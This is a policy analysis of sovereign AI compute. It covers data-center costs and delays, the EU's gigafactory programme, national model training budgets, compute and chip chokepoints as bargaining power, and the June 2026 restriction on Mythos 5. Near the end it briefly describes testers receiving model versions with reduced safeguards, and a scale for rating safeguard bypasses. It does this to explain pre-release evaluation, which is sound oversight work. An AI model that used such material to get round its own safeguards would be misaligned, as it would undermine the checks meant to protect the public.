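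## What domestic AI computing power costs and earns

A country that requires data to stay within its borders needs machines there to process it. Companies own most of those machines, and many governments now want some of their own. Either way, most of the money goes to imported chips that the owner will have to replace within a few years.

### Chips, and then more chips

Bank of America research cited in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts IT equipment at about 80 percent of the cost of building an AI data center. The equipment is mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the computing, and the servers that hold them. Engineering, construction, electrical systems, cooling and generators make up the other 20 percent, and land adds about 1 percent. McKinsey puts the equipment share at 66 percent, perhaps because its figures include ordinary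 data centers.

Chips cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labor lowers only the small part of the total cost that isn't chips. India has much lower construction and labor costs than the United States, but the paper ranks it as the less profitable place to build because projects there take longer.

The 80 percent covers only the first set of chips. The building can last for decades, but operators replace the chips every three to six years because newer ones do more computing per dollar and per watt, and customers will pay less over time for an hour on the old ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt site could earn nearly $200 million a month, and that its monthly earnings could fall into the tens of millions before the owner replaces the chips. If each set of chips costs the same, an owner who buys new ones every four years needs three sets in twelve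 years, which raises equipment from 80 percent of capital spending to about 92 percent.

Middle powers send most of that money abroad, since American companies design nearly all AI chips. South Korea gets some of it back through its companies' memory chip sales.

A site also loses value even when nobody uses it. If a data center costs €5 billion and €4 billion of that is equipment with a four-year life, the equipment loses about €83 million of its value every month. The investment firm New Street Research estimates that the yearly loss of value on chips and servers is about seven times the power bill.

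### A 100-megawatt site in ten countries

*The Compute Coalition* uses a financial model of one hypothetical site to compare ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the United States. The site would draw 100 megawatts, about half the power that OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was using in December 2025 to run an estimated 100,000 chips.

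For each one, the model estimates when the site would open, gives it a year to reach full capacity and projects twelve years of revenue. It subtracts the costs of equipment, construction, electricity, maintenance, staff and tax. For the years after that, it adds eight times the site's average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. It discounts future amounts at about 6 percent a year, the cost of capital for a large American technology company. The result is the site's life-cycle value, roughly $10 billion for the United States.

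Delay reduces that value more than any other obstacle the paper considers. The table gives its estimates for the American site.

| Change | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with 60 percent of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |
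| Hot climate instead of Finland's | $60 million |

A data centre that opens late misses the months when its chips would have been new and earned the highest rent. The delay usually leaves little money idle, because the chips arrive near the end of construction. But a developer that has borrowed in advance pays interest while it waits, and a company that trains its own models falls behind its rivals.

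The paper measures time to power from when a project has its land and energy permits to when its chips are running. The average is about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries take two to three years. The main cause of delay is connecting to the electricity grid. Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI first. Germany's grid is among the most congested in Europe, and cloud data centers in hubs like Frankfurt already use much of the local capacity. One South Korean transmission line is eight years behind its planned 2019 completion date.

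Some developers generate power on site, usually with gas turbines, until they get a grid connection. In the United States this lets them start about a year sooner. The model runs each site twice, once waiting for the grid and once starting on its own power, and averages the results.

### Eighteen months in Germany

A German site opens about 18 months later than an American one. At roughly $550 million a year, the delay costs about $825 million, or 8 percent of the site's value. The model itself gives $877 million for an 18-month delay, and multiplying its figure for a three-month delay by six gives nearly $1.1 billion. The estimates differ because the model discounts money by whole years, so a delay that pushes a large chip purchase into the next year can make a site look better. The method is only precise enough to put the cost at $0.8–1.1 billion.

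The timelines also depend partly on judgment. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues started with 20 large projects from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. The projects averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with a grid connection. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because the database may favor unusually fast projects and the queues are getting longer. For Indian sites on the grid, they relied heavily on two projects by the data center company Colt. They have "moderate-to-low confidence" in their estimates outside the United States. If the German figure were six months too high, the gap would shrink by a third.

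Speed matters less where power is expensive. British industrial electricity costs about three times as much as American. The loss in the model rises in proportion to the price, so an American site paying British prices would lose about $880 million, as much as it would lose by opening 18 months late. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) cites a European Commission report that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. A European government that followed the paper's advice to put speed before energy prices could still lose as much to expensive power as it saved by avoiding delay.

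The ranking of countries depends even more on the assumption that a chip earns the same everywhere. The model assumes that a GB200, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, rents for $10 an hour and that customers use 70 percent of the available hours. The paper calculates that a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a site's value. In its comparison of prices for the previous generation of Nvidia chips, most countries were within 10 percent of one another, but South Korea was 23 percent higher. At that rate, 23 percent more revenue would add almost 40 percent to a South Korean site's value, while opening 16 months later than an American site would lower it by about 7 percent. South Korea would then be the best place to build instead of one of the slowest and least attractive. The paper concludes only that South Korea could be more competitive than it first appeared, and notes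 that these prices are for inference and may change as more data centers open.

The roughly $10 billion is also uncertain. Valuing the later years on earnings before depreciation tends to overstate the value of a business whose main asset wears out in four years, although a multiple of eight may be low enough to allow for this. The price of $10 an hour is close to the lowest advertised rate for customers who rent without a contract, and large customers usually pay less. A European consortium would probably borrow at more than 6 percent. The finding that delays are expensive should still hold despite these problems, but the order of the ten countries might change.

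### Why the paper opposes subsidies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to spend public money attracting data centers, because a site that can get power is already very profitable. A chip that earns $10 an hour and is in use 70 percent of the time brings in about $61,000 a year. Leicht's budget for a joint frontier lab implies that each chip costs $92,000–100,000, including its share of the building. The chip's revenue would cover that cost in less than two years, so companies need a grid connection more than they need public money.

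Subsidies also have to be very large to matter, because chips make up most of a data center's cost. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign data center operators that serve customers worldwide. It could save a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, about what the site would gain by opening a year sooner. According to the paper, faster approvals would probably cost the treasury less. They would also be safer if AI investment turned out to be a bubble, since the government would not be committed to decades of tax breaks.

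The paper suggests making developers pay to keep their place in the queue for grid connections. Industry insiders report that two-thirds of data center requests are withdrawn when developers have to pay. Texas lets power plants connect before the grid operator has finished upgrading the lines, and reduces their output when the lines are full. Plants there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country. Britain made a similar change in 2010, which cut average connection times by five years, but it compensates power plants for switching off, which costs consumers at least £1 billion a year.

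This is good advice for a government that wants data centers, but it is less useful to one that wants control over them. A government that hosts an American company's data center can tax it, require it to work with local partners and make it keep certain data in the country. But the government doesn't control the models that run there, and those models will fall behind unless their owner keeps updating them. Without a contract that reserves some capacity, a ministry that needs chips during a shortage has to queue with the other customers. The paper acknowledges most of these limits but treats them as less serious than a government that distrusts Washington would, because the paper's aim is an American-led coalition of democracies.

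*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes an agreement signed in February 2026 under which G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, will set up a supercomputer in India with hardware from the American company Cerebras. Emirati capital pays for it, and Indian law governs the data. G42 plans to build, own and operate such facilities for other governments too. India gets computing power and legal authority over its use, but it depends on both the United Arab Emirates and the United States instead of on one foreign country.

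### Europe's gigafactories

The EU's AI gigafactories are the largest shared public program among the middle powers. On November 13, 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen still described the plan as seven sites at about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. Four sites are intended to have at least 75,000 AI chips each and the other three at least 100,000 each, according to the Dutch innovation body Holland High Tech. Together, the seven sites would more than double the capacity of the 19 smaller AI data centers that the EU already supports.

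The seven sites would have at least 600,000 chips in total, at about €50,000 ($57,000) per chip. Leicht's budget implies $92,000–100,000 per chip, which would raise the cost of the seven sites to €48–53 billion. Bidders might close the gap by using cheaper chips, or by opening with fewer and expanding later. The Commission estimates that each site needs "at least" €4–5 billion, so the headline figure may be closer to a minimum than a budget.

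Very little of the money for the EU's AI gigafactories is certain, even within the third that is meant to be public. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European digital-policy think tank Open Future, reports from the tender documents that the EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, which participating countries must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget after 2027, which governments have not yet adopted.

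Public bodies promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than pay for construction. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17 percent of the cost of the site's computing equipment, and member states must buy at least as much as the EU does. The private consortium finances everything up front and can show its lenders a guaranteed customer. If a site never opens, taxpayers owe nothing for computing time.

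This design fits the economics better than a construction grant would. In a footnote, Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that subsidizing demand may be more useful than subsidizing supply, because revenue strongly affects a site's value. But they expect the gigafactories to be much slower than commercial projects, and slow grid connections could offset most of the help. Suppose a site has €4 billion of computing equipment and 100,000 chips, which would draw about 200 megawatts. At the 17 percent limit, with member states matching it, public purchases would total almost €1.4 billion ($1.6 billion). An 18-month delay there would cost around $1.7 billion.

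The program is already late. Companies sent the Commission 76 non-binding expressions of interest in June 2025, when it planned up to five sites, but formal bidding did not open until July 30, 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on October 22 that the Commission had moved the first deadline from November 12 to December 3 after receiving no bids. The lack of bids is weak evidence that companies are not interested, because consortia often wait until the last days to bid. On November 5 the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU (2026), moved the deadline for one of the two lots to February 4, 2027, so that member states could finish their national budget procedures, but kept December 3 for the other.

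Sites must be operating within 18 months of signing a contract, so the first could open in the second half of 2028 if everything goes well. Only consortia that already have power available are likely to meet that deadline. France has an advantage because it has prepared twelve sites with land permits and four others near power stations that can connect almost immediately.

The chips will be mostly American. The European Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware, following up on the EU's trade deal with the United States, according to its announcement, *EU launches AI gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

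The customers may be American too. Each site needs buyers for the capacity that public bodies do not take, and the tender lets big cloud companies act as anchor customers. Their own services there "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty" of the site. Open Future concludes that the companies with enough demand to make the sites viable will probably include those whose dominance the program is supposed to reduce. Bidders must explain how they would attract more European customers over time. If they fail to do so, European governments will have helped to finance data centers for Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which have long built their own without such help.

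### Promises and machines elsewhere

A government's announced budget is a poor guide to how many chips it will get. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud has a budget of almost $900,000 per chip, about nine times the cost in Leicht's estimate. Most of that money must be going to things other than chips and buildings, such as software and services. The Sovereign AI Index also lists a computing project at the University of Cape Town that is part of a $78 million partnership, but CNAS found that the project's own infrastructure grant is about $4.2 million.

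India has the clearest record of delivering domestic computing power. Its cabinet approved ₹10,372 crore, about $1.25 billion, for the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. By early 2026 the mission's computing facility had 38,000 GPUs, according to Joshi, all from American companies. That is fewer chips than the smallest planned gigafactory would have. The $5.5 billion of private AI investment since the mission began is separate from the mission's budget.

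South Korea has been promised far more AI chips than are publicly known to be operating there. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 GPUs, including about 50,000 for government-led projects. Eight months later, *The Compute Coalition* found no major AI chip cluster publicly known to be operating there. There were smaller clusters, such as the one SK Telecom used to train A.X K1, one of South Korea's national models. It had up to 1,536 Nvidia chips, which the company had bought itself, with government grants of undisclosed size.

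Japan's Noetra cluster is still a plan. Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$2 billion over five years for AI compute. In June 2025, the UK government promised £1 billion to expand its public research computing twentyfold by 2030. Both are multi-year promises, so neither figure measures the computing power researchers can use today.

The British government also relies on private companies. Its AI Growth Zones offer them cheaper electricity, quicker planning decisions and grid connections up to five years sooner. The need for speed is clear from one large site in Northumberland, which is expected to start operating in 2030 and reach its full 720 megawatts in 2036. By then, an owner who replaces chips every four years would already be replacing the first ones.

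Governments say much more about how many chips they are buying than about how many hours people use them, but whether the money was well spent depends on utilization. In the Carnegie model, a site that sold 50 percent of its hours instead of 70 percent would earn 29 percent less. At the paper's ratio, it would lose almost half its value, far more than if it opened 18 months late.

### A model for $8–14 million

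Governments can train a model for far less than a gigafactory costs. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz et al., 2025) estimates what it would cost Brazil and Mexico to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2024. The goal was a model that public bodies could audit and that was good enough for teaching, legal work and public administration in the local language, rather than a frontier model.

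The study starts with the number of chips:

chips = total operations / (training time in seconds × chip's peak speed × 0.552)

Training takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations in total, and the study assumes it runs at 0.552 of a chip's peak speed. With Nvidia's H100 chips and 90 days, the formula gives about 350 chips. The study prices each chip at $33,000 and adds 30 percent for the rest of the hardware, plus electricity. The total is about $14 million, or a little over $8 million if training takes 150 days, since a slower schedule needs fewer chips. With the older A100 chip, the total is $19–32 million. Electricity never exceeds $0.4 million.

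These are rough figures. The study's totals for Brazil and Mexico are almost identical, even though it assumes that Brazil charges a 16 percent import duty on chips and Mexico charges none. The study also leaves out staff, data and failed training runs.

A.X K1, which is about the same size as DeepSeek-V3, provides a check on the study's estimate. SK Telecom trained it for roughly 73 days on 1,024 and later 1,536 H200 chips, which compute at about the same speed as the H100. That is 75,000–112,000 chip-days, while the study's formula gives only about 31,000 for a somewhat larger job. The true requirement is probably at least two or three times the study's estimate. At the study's prices, 1,536 chips would cost about $66 million, more than the $52 million it treats as affordable for a government.

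But the study also counts the full price of the hardware as the cost of one model. A.X K1 used the chips for 73 days, or 5 percent of their four-year life, so its share of a $66 million cluster would be only about $3 million. A government can train a national model that cheaply if it has plenty of other work for the chips, but if it buys the cluster for a single model, that model costs the full $66 million.

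Even at that price, a new model at DeepSeek-V3's level would be much weaker than the open-weight models that anyone can now download.

### What else the money could buy

Public money for computing could instead go to the power grid. Transformers and power lines work for decades, longer than chips, and they serve factories and homes as well as data centers. Leicht's estimate for a joint frontier lab included $10 billion for grid upgrades and power plants, close to the €10 billion of public money intended for the gigafactories. If a power shortage is keeping data centers away, spending on the grid could bring more computing into a country than buying chips would, though foreign companies would own much of it.

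Where the grid is full, the scarcest resource may be a connection to it. A German steelworks that wants to switch from coal to electric furnaces competes with data centers for the same capacity. No AI budget includes the loss to the steelworks if a data center gets that capacity.

A government could also rent. Take a chip that costs $95,000 including its share of the building, near the middle of the range from Leicht's figures. Equipment accounts for $76,000 of this and loses $19,000 of its value each year over four years. The building adds about $1,600 a year over twelve years, and electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour adds about $1,350. The total is around $22,000 a year, before staff, maintenance and interest. Owning is cheaper than renting when

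share of hours in use > 22,000 / (8,760 × hourly rental price)

because there are 8,760 hours in a year. At $10 an hour, the owner needs to keep the chip busy for only 25 percent of the time. But rental prices fall as newer chips arrive. At $5 an hour the threshold is 50 percent, and at $3 it is 84 percent. A public cluster that spends two years filling up with users would therefore get busy just as renting became cheap. Part of the return may be insurance against a foreign cutoff, which this comparison leaves out.

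### What would show whether it pays

Records of chip use would help most. An operator knows how many hours each chip worked and for whom, and a government could require it to publish the totals by type of customer. A gigafactory that used 80 percent of its capacity for European start-ups, universities and hospitals would be serving its purpose, but if it used the same share for an American cloud company's services, it would be a commercial success and a failure as a sovereignty program. The number of requests a site turns down would show whether it was too small. If half of a site's capacity is unused, it matters whether users found the price too high, the software too hard to use or the chips too old.

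These calculations assume a four-year life for chips. Rental and resale prices for older chips would show how quickly they lose value. A government that bought too many could recover much of its money if three-year-old chips still sell for half their original price, but little if they sell for a tenth. Prices from a normal year may overstate what it could recover, because a slump in AI spending would push many owners to sell at once.

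Governments also need to know what companies would have built without public support, which usage records cannot show. The EU could compare the sites that win public contracts with those that bid and lose. If most of the losing bidders build anyway, the program has added little capacity, although public bodies would still have the computing hours reserved for them. Some companies do not need the support. Mistral, for example, invested billions in data centers in France and Sweden in early 2026, months before bidding for the gigafactories opened.

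## Does computing power give a country bargaining power?

Governments that pay for data centers often hope to gain influence abroad as well as domestic computing capacity. To have leverage, a country must control something that the other side needs and cannot quickly replace. The other side must also believe that the country would withhold it, which is only plausible if withholding it would harm the country less than giving way.

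Washington's control over Mythos 5 easily passed this test in June 2026. A foreign cyberdefense agency wanted the model and could not easily replace it. Anthropic bore the lost sales, so withholding the model cost the Commerce Department little. The cutoff also took effect within hours, which is unusual.

### Hosting American data centers

American AI companies need foreign sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe U.S. grids that cannot add power fast enough, bills in several states to block new data centers, and foreign customers whose laws require local processing. They argue that a host country gains power over a company once the company has invested in a site there, because a government can regulate or inspect a company on its own soil more easily than one that serves its citizens from another continent.

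They also compare a large host to a member of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. They argue that even a single-digit share of the world's compute would probably be enough to inflict real costs if the host could credibly take it offline. Nobody can stockpile AI as countries stockpile oil, so users would feel a shortage immediately. The paper does not estimate these costs.

Scholars of foreign investment call the shift in bargaining power toward a host country the obsolescing bargain. A mining company has more power than the government until it has dug the mine, when the advantage passes to the government. Data centers fit this pattern only for a few years at a time. A copper deposit keeps its value during a dispute, but AI chips lose most of theirs in about four years, and the host cannot replace them without American suppliers. A government that seized a data center would be left with chips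 that nobody would replace, and it would scare off other investors. The threat of seizure gives a government the most bargaining power just after new chips arrive.

Companies can also choose among host countries, and an operator with sites in several countries can move work between them if it has spare capacity. Host countries therefore have more leverage when compute is scarce.

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest as a host. It hosts a Stargate site, and in May 2025 it secured the United States' agreement for G42 to buy and run a large number of leading Nvidia chips. The Emirates won this bargaining gain by being useful, without making threats.

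War has since weakened the Emirates' bargaining position. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. A host that may need American help to protect its data centers is less likely to threaten to switch them off. The Emirates has other partners, including France, with which it is pursuing an AI data center venture worth more than $30 billion, but that venture will probably need American chips too.

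### How much compute is enough to matter

In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht asks how much compute a country would need to become an "AI oil state". As a rough benchmark, he uses the share of world oil production that a major oil power controlled in the 2010s, around 5 percent. The share needed for compute might be higher, because compute exporters have no cartel to coordinate them, or lower, because their customers have no reserves of compute.

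Almost no middle power has close to 5 percent of the world's AI compute. About 90 percent is in the United States and China, so at most two other countries could reach that benchmark. The whole EU has less than 5 percent. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

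Leicht's best case was the Emirates. He thought its deal could bring it the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2026 and up to 20 million in the 2030s, or perhaps 5–10 percent of world supply. That share may be too high. Multiplying Stanford HAI's worldwide count by its annual growth factor of 3.3 gives about 56 million H100 equivalents, of which 2 million would be 3.5 percent.

He expected the EU's gigafactories and France's own projects to have about 2 percent of world capacity between them once they opened in early 2027. The first gigafactory is now unlikely to open before the second half of 2028. If world capacity keeps growing at the same rate, a project that opens eighteen months late with the chips it originally planned will have a sixth of the share it would have had on time.

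A country that did reach the benchmark could rent out capacity at a profit. It could also restrict supply under a pretext such as repairs, as oil producers have done. It could gain influence by supplying a rich country that recognized its shortage of compute late, much as Qatar did in Berlin when Germany lost its Russian gas. In a serious conflict between the United States and China, it could change sides and take its chips with it. Leicht regards this as a last resort, because in normal times it would be strategically ruinous.

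All of these depend on having capacity that foreigners use or want. A cluster that processes a country's own pensions or trains a model in its own language may be well worth having, but no foreign government would be affected if it shut down. It helps in a negotiation only indirectly, by making it easier to refuse a bad deal. Leicht found that most middle powers' projects were for 100,000 to 500,000 H100 equivalents, which is too few to influence the world market, and that they were seldom matched to any estimate of domestic demand.

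He thinks the lasting asset is the ability to get chips running cheaply and at scale, because other countries may have chips but no power to run them. He expects the Emirates to have this ability and thinks Saudi Arabia might. He is nearly certain that the EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea will not, because of their energy prices and regulation. Carnegie's later estimates of how long projects take in Germany and South Korea support his view.

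### Lithography machines and memory chips

Countries that supply the chip industry seem to have more leverage than countries that host computing power. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as holders of key chokepoints. The Dutch company ASML has no rival in extreme ultraviolet lithography. Almost all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, comes from the Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. Micron could not quickly replace the Korean supply.

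These suppliers could do serious damage, but they would find it hard to limit that damage to the country they were targeting. ASML's most important customers include TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, so a Dutch embargo would hurt Taiwan and South Korea before it hurt companies in California. It would also work slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they already had, at least while ASML serviced them. The embargo would mostly reduce the number of chips made years later. If South Korea stopped exporting memory, AI chip shipments would fall within months, but South Korea would lose some of its most valuable exports, and it relies on American troops for its defense.

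A government would also need the legal power to stop its companies from selling. CSIS finds the existing international export control system too slow and inflexible for targeted measures like those the United States uses against China. CSIS is discussing how allies could join in restricting China, and using such powers against Washington would take far more political will.

These countries may find it easier to withhold their cooperation. MIT Center for International Studies' *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* points out that American restrictions on China depend on a supply chain that runs through Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. If the Dutch government enforced them less strictly, ASML would sell more machines to China. A threat to do so is believable because, unlike an embargo on American customers, it would be profitable to carry out.

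The US can counter that threat too. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego. Samsung and SK Hynix, the companies best placed to withhold memory from American chip designers, need American permission to send US-made chipmaking tools to their large memory plants in China. Tom's Hardware's *US grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments* reports that their standing exemption lapsed at the end of 2025 and that Washington now approves shipments a year at a time.

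A country that controls a critical supply can win concessions from the United States, as China showed in 2025. That October, China announced broad export controls on rare-earth minerals, and within weeks the two governments agreed to a trade truce. As part of it, the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. But China does not depend on the United States for its defense, and it could survive a trade war that few middle powers would risk.

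### Were hosts and suppliers treated better in June?

There is no sign that they were. The June 12 order covered all foreigners, so it is weak evidence of how Washington regards particular countries. The June 26 list is better evidence, because officials had had two weeks to decide which organizations could have Mythos 5 back, and they chose only American ones.

Samsung and SK Hynix were obvious candidates for the list. They had joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing on June 2, according to Herald Business, though The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* describes their membership only as reported. Commerce did not add them, even though American AI chips need their memory. Hosting Stargate did not get any Emirati organization onto the list either.

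Another Korean company had already fared worse. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, citing Wired, reports that days before the general order, the White House had Anthropic revoke SK Telecom's access to Mythos over alleged ties to China. Anthropic complied immediately.

European governments complained and tried persuasion. A Commission spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners (SiliconANGLE, 2026). British MP Tom Tugendhat protested that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost Fable, which they were using for vital research, though it had been on sale for only three days.

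At the G7 summit in Evian from June 15 to 17, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. President Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). In The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen argued that American models and Europe's growing market for industrial AI complemented each other. None of these leaders is known to have threatened to withhold anything.

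Commerce lifted the controls thirteen days after the summit, so the appeals may have helped. But the public explanations concern the government's negotiation with Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to align Fable with American interests. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

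In June, then, holding a chokepoint did not deter the restriction or get a supplier country's companies an early exemption. Neither The Hague nor Seoul is known to have made a threat, so what one would have achieved is unknown. Governments also bargain in private, and a threat that works may never become public, so the lack of known successes is weaker evidence against bargaining power than it seems.

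### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, comes closest to a standing agreement on access to AI technology. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members agree to cooperate on supply chains, investment security and the protection of sensitive technology. The declaration mentions frontier models among the technologies to cooperate on, and members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. This wording does not oblige members to provide access, and the declaration includes no procedure for a partner that loses it.

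That promise did little for the members during the cutoff. Japan, South Korea, the UK and the Emirates had signed before it began. The EU signed on June 25 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*, an Indian news agency report, names Germany and the Netherlands among that week's new members. On June 26, Commerce left all of them off its list.

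The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) quotes a State Department representative as saying that American technological dominance and protecting critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". Jacob Helberg, who leads the initiative, said the United States was carefully managing the release of its best models so that friends and partners would not be attacked. If Washington sees withholding a model as protecting its allies, membership in the consortium gives them little ground to object.

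At the same summit, 35 countries signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They said they wanted "pro-growth" regulation, more access to compute and joint exports of AI technology, but did not commit to testing models for dangerous capabilities. The regulatory news service MLex, in *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), summarizes this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement's wording is softer than that, but in this case Washington was influencing how its partners govern AI, not the other way around.

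According to a March article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some people saw Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Such a club could give its smaller members collective leverage, but the United States is at the center of this one. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which each partner makes its own agreement with Washington. He calls Pax Silica the best available forum of its kind, but finds few tangible results so far and warns that it will not achieve its aims if partners see no clear benefits.

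On November 15, ten members, including Japan, South Korea, the UK, India, Qatar and the Emirates, signed a further declaration in San Francisco. It proposes five working groups on subjects such as AI adoption and technology security. The Netherlands and the EU did not sign, although ASML is Dutch. The meeting was billed as a retreat for founders, which may fully explain their absence. The State Department has also announced a $250 million fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress has provided or the department has spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

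### Running on American chips

Most sovereign compute runs on American chips, so a government that tried to use its data centers as leverage would have to consider whether Washington would still sell it the next generation. The Biden administration's "diffusion framework" would have capped how many advanced chips most countries could import, but the Trump administration scrapped it in 2025. Leicht noticed that middle powers' projects were still roughly the size the framework would have allowed, and that their sponsors seemed content to wait for Washington's next policy.

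Refusing to sell a host country new chips works slowly, because the chips it already has keep running. But if world capacity keeps growing at its current rate, a host with 5 percent of it would have less than half a percent within a couple of years, and would lose its leverage. China makes too few AI chips to replace the lost supply.

Export controls could extend to who may use a cluster. *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* (Kim, 2026) argues that data centers can spread technology through access alone, without any equipment crossing a border, which is a problem for export rules designed around physical shipments. If governments closed that gap, an American license for chips in Seoul could include conditions on who may log in to them, whether from South Korea or anywhere else.

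Washington has reasons to hold back, since every refusal costs American companies sales and gives other governments a reason to look for alternatives, including Chinese open-weight models. Bean thinks the administration wants to discourage countries from pursuing digital sovereignty, which it can do only if American technology seems dependable. These incentives give any good customer some protection, including governments without their own data centers.

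### Access to AI and influence over how it develops

Nearly all of this evidence concerns access. The Emirates bargained for chips, South Korea's memory makers for permission to equip their factories, and the G7 for use of Mythos. None is known to have asked for a lab to delay a model, test it more thoroughly or train it differently. The evidence cannot show that such a request would fail, though Washington has more reason to refuse one than to refuse a request for access.

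The clearest concession on safety in June went to the United States. Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities its models before release, and said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways to bypass safeguards. The US government had just used its legal power to stop the company from selling a product. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to go public and could not risk that the government might switch its models off again. No middle power has comparable authority over an American lab, though the EU can set conditions for selling in its market.

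Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that countries providing the infrastructure where a model is trained and run will have a substantial say over which safety evaluations it must pass. This is plausible for models that are run but not trained in the host country. Influence over training would require frontier training to take place there, and the 100-megawatt site they model is, by their own account, no longer big enough for that.

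Delegates from national AI safety institutes, unsettled by the cutoff, met in Seoul in July and called for earlier access to American government information before similar actions (Yoo 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). The request was modest, and there is no public sign that South Korea linked it to memory chips.

### What would settle the question

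The next restriction will help answer this question, especially if Washington again readmits organizations in stages. If ASML, SK Hynix or an Emirati company gets a model back before comparable companies in countries with nothing to withhold, that will be good evidence of leverage. If the G7's proposed scheme comes into force, its list of members could allow the same comparison.

Some evidence may come sooner. Samsung's and SK Hynix's licenses for their Chinese plants cover only 2026, so the terms for 2027 will show whether Washington is tightening or loosening its control over them. Amazon's records from March would show how quickly it moved customers out of its damaged Gulf data centers. If the move took hours and few customers noticed, a host country would gain little bargaining power by threatening to switch off a few sites.

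It would also help if governments published their hosting contracts. The most useful clause to look for would guarantee the host a share of the capacity or continued access to the operator's models, with compensation if an American order interrupts either. Without compensation, the guarantee would be worth little in a case like June's, when Anthropic had no choice.

Stronger evidence is needed to show that a country can influence how AI develops. Suppose the Netherlands agreed to help with export controls only if American labs gave a Dutch institute several weeks to test each frontier model before release. If a lab then delayed a launch because of what the institute found, that would show that a country can use its control of a chokepoint to make AI safer, provided the lab had not already planned to do the same for Washington. If the Dutch government instead asked, was refused and kept cooperating,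 Washington would have good reason to ignore its next such request.

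## Does sovereignty give a government access to inspect frontier models?

The UK and the EU appear to have the best access of any middle power for inspecting frontier models, and neither got it through data centers. The UK built a team of testers that AI companies were willing to work with. The EU passed a law that companies must obey to sell in Europe, though it began enforcing the rules on frontier models only in August 2026.

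### What an inspector can learn

Access before release is the most valuable, because the developer can still change the model or hold it back. How much testers learn also depends on which version they get. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testers who ask it to plan an attack on a power grid may not be able to tell whether it lacks the ability or is only refusing. Developers can instead supply a version with reduced safeguards, which lets testers see what someone who stole the model could do with it. Repeated tests also reveal trends. The UK AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the pace was increasing.

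Technical documents cover what testers can't find by questioning a model, such as its training data, which risks the developer looked for and what it did about them. The developer writes these documents, so they are most useful to officials who know enough to spot what is missing.

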